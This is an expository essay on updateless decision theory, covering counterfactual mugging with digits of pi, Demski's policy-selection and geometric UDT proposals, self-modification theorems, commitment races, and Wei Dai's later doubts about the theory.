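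Nesov's predictor takes her program, replaces the result of her calculation with "even", and runs the altered program to see whether it pays. Suppose she resolves to pay only if the digit is odd, and it is odd. If the predictor simply forecast what she will do, it would predict that she pays, and she would collect $10,000 despite being unwilling to pay in the even case. The altered program doesn't pay, so she gets nothing.

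Wei Dai asked what would happen if the puzzle used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. The predictor would then need to know what she would do if 0 were odd. Dai thinks this question has no objective answer, because the answer depends on how the predictor alters her program. Nesov replied that her knowledge of the digit is easy to alter because it comes from a single calculation, while basic facts about odd and even numbers affect her reasoning everywhere. Dai noted that the difficulty disappears if the predictor asks what she would do if *told* that the digit was even, because it can then run her program unaltered and give it that message.

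Let q be the probability of "even" at the moment from which she judges. Paying is worth (1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100, which is positive if q is below about 99%. An agent who had already calculated the digit when the predictor arranged the offer has no reason to pay. An agent who judges by her beliefs before the calculation pays, even if she is now just as certain that the digit is 8. Everyone is ignorant of a coin's result until the toss, but agents can learn the digit at different times, so two updateless agents with the same goals and the same present knowledge can disagree about whether to pay.

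The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for continuing to pay. Suppose an AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a program that will answer the predictor for it. The program will have all the computing power it needs, so the AI only has to decide whether the program pays. Having it pay is equivalent to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which the AI should do. If the AI wants its later choices to match the program it would have written, it must pay even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

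A commenter under the same post suggests a limit. If the fact were as simple as 1 = 1, the agent would have known it before she could commit to anything, so it is unclear whether even an updateless agent should pay.

### Paying $100 for a chance of $101

Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 on heads. On tails it pays only $101, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If it never errs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $101 − ½ × $100 = 50 cents before the toss. A fully updateless agent therefore hands over the $100 even after seeing heads.

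An agent who sees heads may still care about the tails branch, but only w times as much as about her own. She pays if w times the prize is more than $100.

| Prize on tails | She pays if w is above |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% |
| $1,000 | 10% |
| $101 | 99% |

So someone who would pay in the original puzzle might care only slightly about the other branch. The smaller prize shows whether she gives both branches equal weight. One intermediate position is to care equally about other people in every branch, but about one's own money only in the branch one is in. That seems to describe many people fairly well. Its drawback is that before the toss, such a person would still want to bind herself to pay for the sake of the 50 cents.

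*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems like counterfactual mugging from ones where the agent herself gains, when she decides, by choosing from an earlier standpoint. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to possible selves she no longer believes in. The claim that paying has a higher expected value therefore depends entirely on her starting probabilities, and someone with different ones can reject it without making an arithmetic mistake.

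### What an agent loses by judging from ignorance

As Dai's urn showed, an updateless agent can use what she learns. If she knew she would meet only Nesov's predictor and quiz hosts who ask whether the digit is even, she could plan to ignore the digit when facing the predictor and use it to answer the hosts.

In practice an updateless agent can't list every situation in advance. For each fact she might learn, she has to judge whether letting her acts depend on it will help her or let others exploit her. She makes that judgement with her earliest beliefs, which may be poor.

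In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski describes a predictor who asks an agent for $100 every week, forever, because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have given her $10,000 every week in which she would have paid. If paying was right in the first week, the same calculation makes it right every week after. After two years of paying, she has lost $10,400 because of one toss. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to start feeling foolish, especially if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

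Demski's other example shows that an updateless agent might not pay even once. Suppose she initially gives a probability of one half to being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on what she observes. She is actually born on Earth, where she meets the coin-tosser. A policy of paying him is worth $4,950 on average if she is on Earth, but she would have missed the lizards' reward if she had been born in Lizard World. If that reward is more than $4,950, she refuses to pay, even though she knows she is on Earth.

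Even at a probability of one in a million, Lizard World would have the same effect if its reward were about $5 billion. An agent who can learn about many kinds of world must start by giving each some probability, and some of them will contain large rewards for odd behaviour. So updateless decision theory recommends paying in counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in the agent's starting beliefs interferes.

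Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, describes the trade-off in a comment on Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). An agent who judges from too early a point has chaotic beliefs because she has not updated on enough, but if she judges from too late a point, she has updated on something she needed to ignore. Soto argues that no general rule can identify the right point, because the agent could know exactly which facts to update on only if she had already thought about all of them or had been lucky in her starting beliefs.

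It doesn't help the agent to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Anyone who can predict her can take advantage of a decision that depends on what she has learned, and a decision that doesn't depend on it is no better informed than one made beforehand.

### Letting an early stage of reasoning choose

Demski's 2017 proposal divides the agent's thinking into two stages. It uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs, much as market prices improve when more traders bet.

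1. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes a later, better set of beliefs and returns an act.
2. She runs the inductor for much longer.
3. She gives the resulting beliefs to the policy and performs the act it returns.

If the whole process takes n steps, the first stage might take log n steps, or about 20 out of a million. When the predictor uses a digit of pi that is too hard to calculate in the first stage, the agent chooses a policy of paying, and she pays even if she learns the digit in the second stage.

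The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Given enough time, she can calculate the prediction and so learn whether the closed box is full. If she then chooses based on that knowledge, she takes both boxes. But in the first stage, she doesn't yet know the prediction. As long as the predictor has time to simulate that stage, she chooses a policy of taking only the closed box and finds it full.

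Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about how long the first stage should be. A shorter stage makes the agent pay even when the digit is easier to calculate, but it also makes the agent's choices depend on cruder beliefs. Richard Ngo asked in a comment why an earlier stage couldn't be used to decide how to use the first one. Soto replied that each extra stage gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves the most important choice to an even more ignorant version of the agent.

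According to Demski, an AI that updates on too little could give control of itself to beings that we don't think exist, like the lizards, while one that updates on too much could miss chances to cooperate with agents who reason as it does. He suggests respecting people's intuitions about which facts to set aside rather than relying on a formula.

### Revising the starting beliefs

Alternatively, the agent could change the probabilities from which she judges, but only for certain reasons. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents who have failed to think of a possibility at all, rather than merely giving it too little weight. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she works out what her original probabilities should have been had she known of it, and judges her commitments by those.

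In one of their examples, Alice has committed herself to a policy and later realises that the predictor might be crazy. Suppose a crazy predictor would do the opposite of what it promises, so that on tails it would give the $10,000 to people who refuse to pay on heads. If Alice should have given this a probability of c from the start, paying is the better policy only if (1 − 2c) × $10,000 is more than $100, which means c must be below 49.5%. Revising c might therefore lead her to stop paying, but seeing the coin land heads would not, because she still gives heads and tails a probability of one half each when she evaluates the policy.

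One of the original authors, commenting on Demski's defence of the idea, adds philosophical reflection on how to choose starting probabilities as a second permitted reason for revision. This makes the theory more flexible, but also makes it harder to say which revisions are permitted. An agent who calculates a digit of pi has reflected too, and she might conclude that no reasonable person should ever have given "odd" a probability of one half.

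Demski supports revision with an example about designing an AI. Suppose its designers want it to use humans' starting beliefs, but can't tell which of two candidates is correct. Acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The AI will be able to work out which is right. Nobody would want it to ignore the answer and keep giving each candidate equal weight, so it should update on at least this question. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are also still finding out which starting beliefs they endorse.

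Demski also considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent updates on every fact sooner or later. Suppose that in week t she decides using only what she knew in week t/2. If the weekly visitor first shows her the coin in week 10, she pays through week 19 and then stops, having lost $1,000. If he tosses a new coin each week, she never stops paying, because she didn't know the latest result in week t/2. These results fit many people's intuitions about both cases. But Demski doesn't endorse the rule as a requirement of rationality, and an agent who follows it would want to modify herself to delay the updating.

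*Geometric UDT* (Demski, November 2025) offers a more concrete proposal. It splits the agent's starting beliefs into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If there is no agreement, the agent updates on what she sees. Otherwise she chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over what updating would give them.

The agent cooperates with her other possible selves only if each of them benefits. In counterfactual mugging, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing if the coin lands heads, so no bargain between the hypotheses "heads" and "tails" is possible, and she refuses. If a second predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads, paying both predictors leaves her $9,900 better off under either hypothesis, so she agrees to pay both.

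The result depends on how one divides the starting beliefs into hypotheses. If heads and tails belong to a single hypothesis, she pays the first predictor as an ordinary updateless agent would. Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* interprets the division as the agent's uncertainty about what she should care about. She never updates if the beliefs are undivided, and she updates on everything if they are divided finely enough. This clarifies what it means to choose between updating and not updating, but she still has to choose.

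### Whether an agent would keep its own rule

Defenders of full updatelessness object that an agent who updates at all will want to rewrite herself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) provides such proofs under explicit assumptions. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent who has them is not motivated to change them.

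Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that a policy's payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would. The two policies have the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify herself.

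Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous decision and never has to trust a later self. They want a result for agents who can't predict their own future choices in detail, so they turn to UDT 1, in which the agent chooses each response separately.

That version can fail to coordinate with itself, as it did with the numbered copies. An agent could then gain by modifying herself, so the second theorem rules out such cases. It assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as hers, she also rates each of its acts at least as highly as her own. By the paper's own account, this comes close to assuming that she believes her decisions are good.

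Their third theorem requires more reasoning from the agent but reaches the same conclusion. It has five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response, and that new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Modifying herself is worth the same as pretending to do so while already being disposed to give the new response.
- When she considers two responses together, she expects the procedure that picks the best one to do at least as well as her own estimate of the best result.
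- She is certain that the best response to one observation, taken alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
- She knows that she follows UDT 1, though not which acts it will recommend.

The third assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They expect the first assumption could be relaxed considerably.

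These theorems answer part of the objection to updateless theories, but they judge self-modification by the agent's starting beliefs throughout. An agent who refuses to pay because of imaginary lizards could satisfy the theorems' assumptions and be content with her rule. The paper that proves them calls the starting beliefs of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", since she has had no time to make them coherent.

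A version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin suggests how an updateless agent might avoid being stuck with bad beliefs. Every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the toss that matters. The predictor then asks for $10 if that toss lands heads and offers $100 if it lands tails.

Suppose first that on tails the predictor considers what she would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. She should then pay only if those tosses put the chance of heads below 10/11. Nine heads out of nine put it at exactly 10/11, so she should refuse after a tenth. Now suppose the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten heads then raises her chance of a reward even when the practice tosses went differently, so she should pay whatever she sees.

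An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence only when the predictor holds it fixed. This rule is attractive because the problem itself determines how far back the agent should go. It would also apply to Nesov's digit if we could say which of the agent's calculations the predictor holds fixed. Demski and colleagues don't yet have a satisfactory account of what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

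### Racing to commit before learning

Another agent can also make ignorance profitable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 5 each | Alice 0, Bob 10 |
| Alice goes straight | Alice 10, Bob 0 | −90 each |

If Alice waits to find out what Bob will do and then makes her best response, Bob can go straight and rely on her to swerve, which gives her 0. If she commits to going straight before learning anything about him, she gets 10 when he swerves and −90 when he doesn't. Committing is worth more than 0 if she is over 90% sure that he will swerve. But if Bob is equally sure about her, they both commit and crash.

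Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). The outcome depends on what each agent has learned about the other before committing, not on who commits first by the clock. Merely thinking about the other player can be a disadvantage, because an agent who realises that her opponent has committed has a reason to give way. Adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once, so each agent has an incentive to adopt one early, when she knows least.

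Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what a formula for dividing gains allows, but they use different formulas. When they meet years later, each makes a demand it considers reasonable, and they end up in an all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents could still make this mistake, because each has a reason to commit before the others do, even though all would benefit from thinking longer. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

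An updateless agent might try to make bullying unprofitable. If Alice goes straight more than 5% of the time against someone who has committed to going straight, Bob expects less than the 5 he would get if they both swerved. If he can predict this, he has no reason to commit. But the policy sometimes requires her to crash into a driver she knows won't swerve, which is another branch in which the policy leaves her worse off. The policy also fails if the two agents disagree about what counts as bullying, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems do.

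*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence could avoid the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. This claim is more modest and assumes that both sides have already raced to commit.

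### Dai's later doubts

In September 2023, fourteen years after proposing updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai wrote that he was "not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". His post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggests that supporters were wrong to present functional decision theory as a clear advance. He thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest if supporters had presented this line of thought as a source of new problems.

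Commitment races are one of the seven problems Dai lists. Another is that people seem to have indexical values, preferences about what happens to *me*, as opposed to anyone exactly like me. An agent with such values may want to change them, because what counts as "me" differs between branches. UDT avoids the problem only because it cannot represent such values, as the debate over Bomb showed. Dai asks what this means for people who care specially about themselves. The same limitation explains why UDT advises paying $100 on heads for the sake of $101 on tails.

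Dai is also unsure whether the theory can treat different approaches to anthropic reasoning as differences in preference, as it did for Sleeping Beauty, without explaining where those preferences come from. Unlike the agent in his original account, humans can't read their own source code, so they can't treat the link between their choices and other agents' choices as a precise mathematical question. Dai does not know how they should reason about it instead. The rest of his list covers how to define logical suppositions, the confusing game theory that results, and the fact that a few CDT agents hidden among many updateless ones can do better than the majority.

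Later work has not settled the problems on his list. Neither the theorems on self-modification nor *Geometric UDT* determines which beliefs an agent should start from. In *Coherent Care*, which is largely a defence of updateless theories, Demski calls the need for such beliefs a real drawback. An agent can apply CDT or EDT knowing only her present situation, but to apply an updateless theory she also needs to know what she should once have believed, including which mathematical truths she should already have known.
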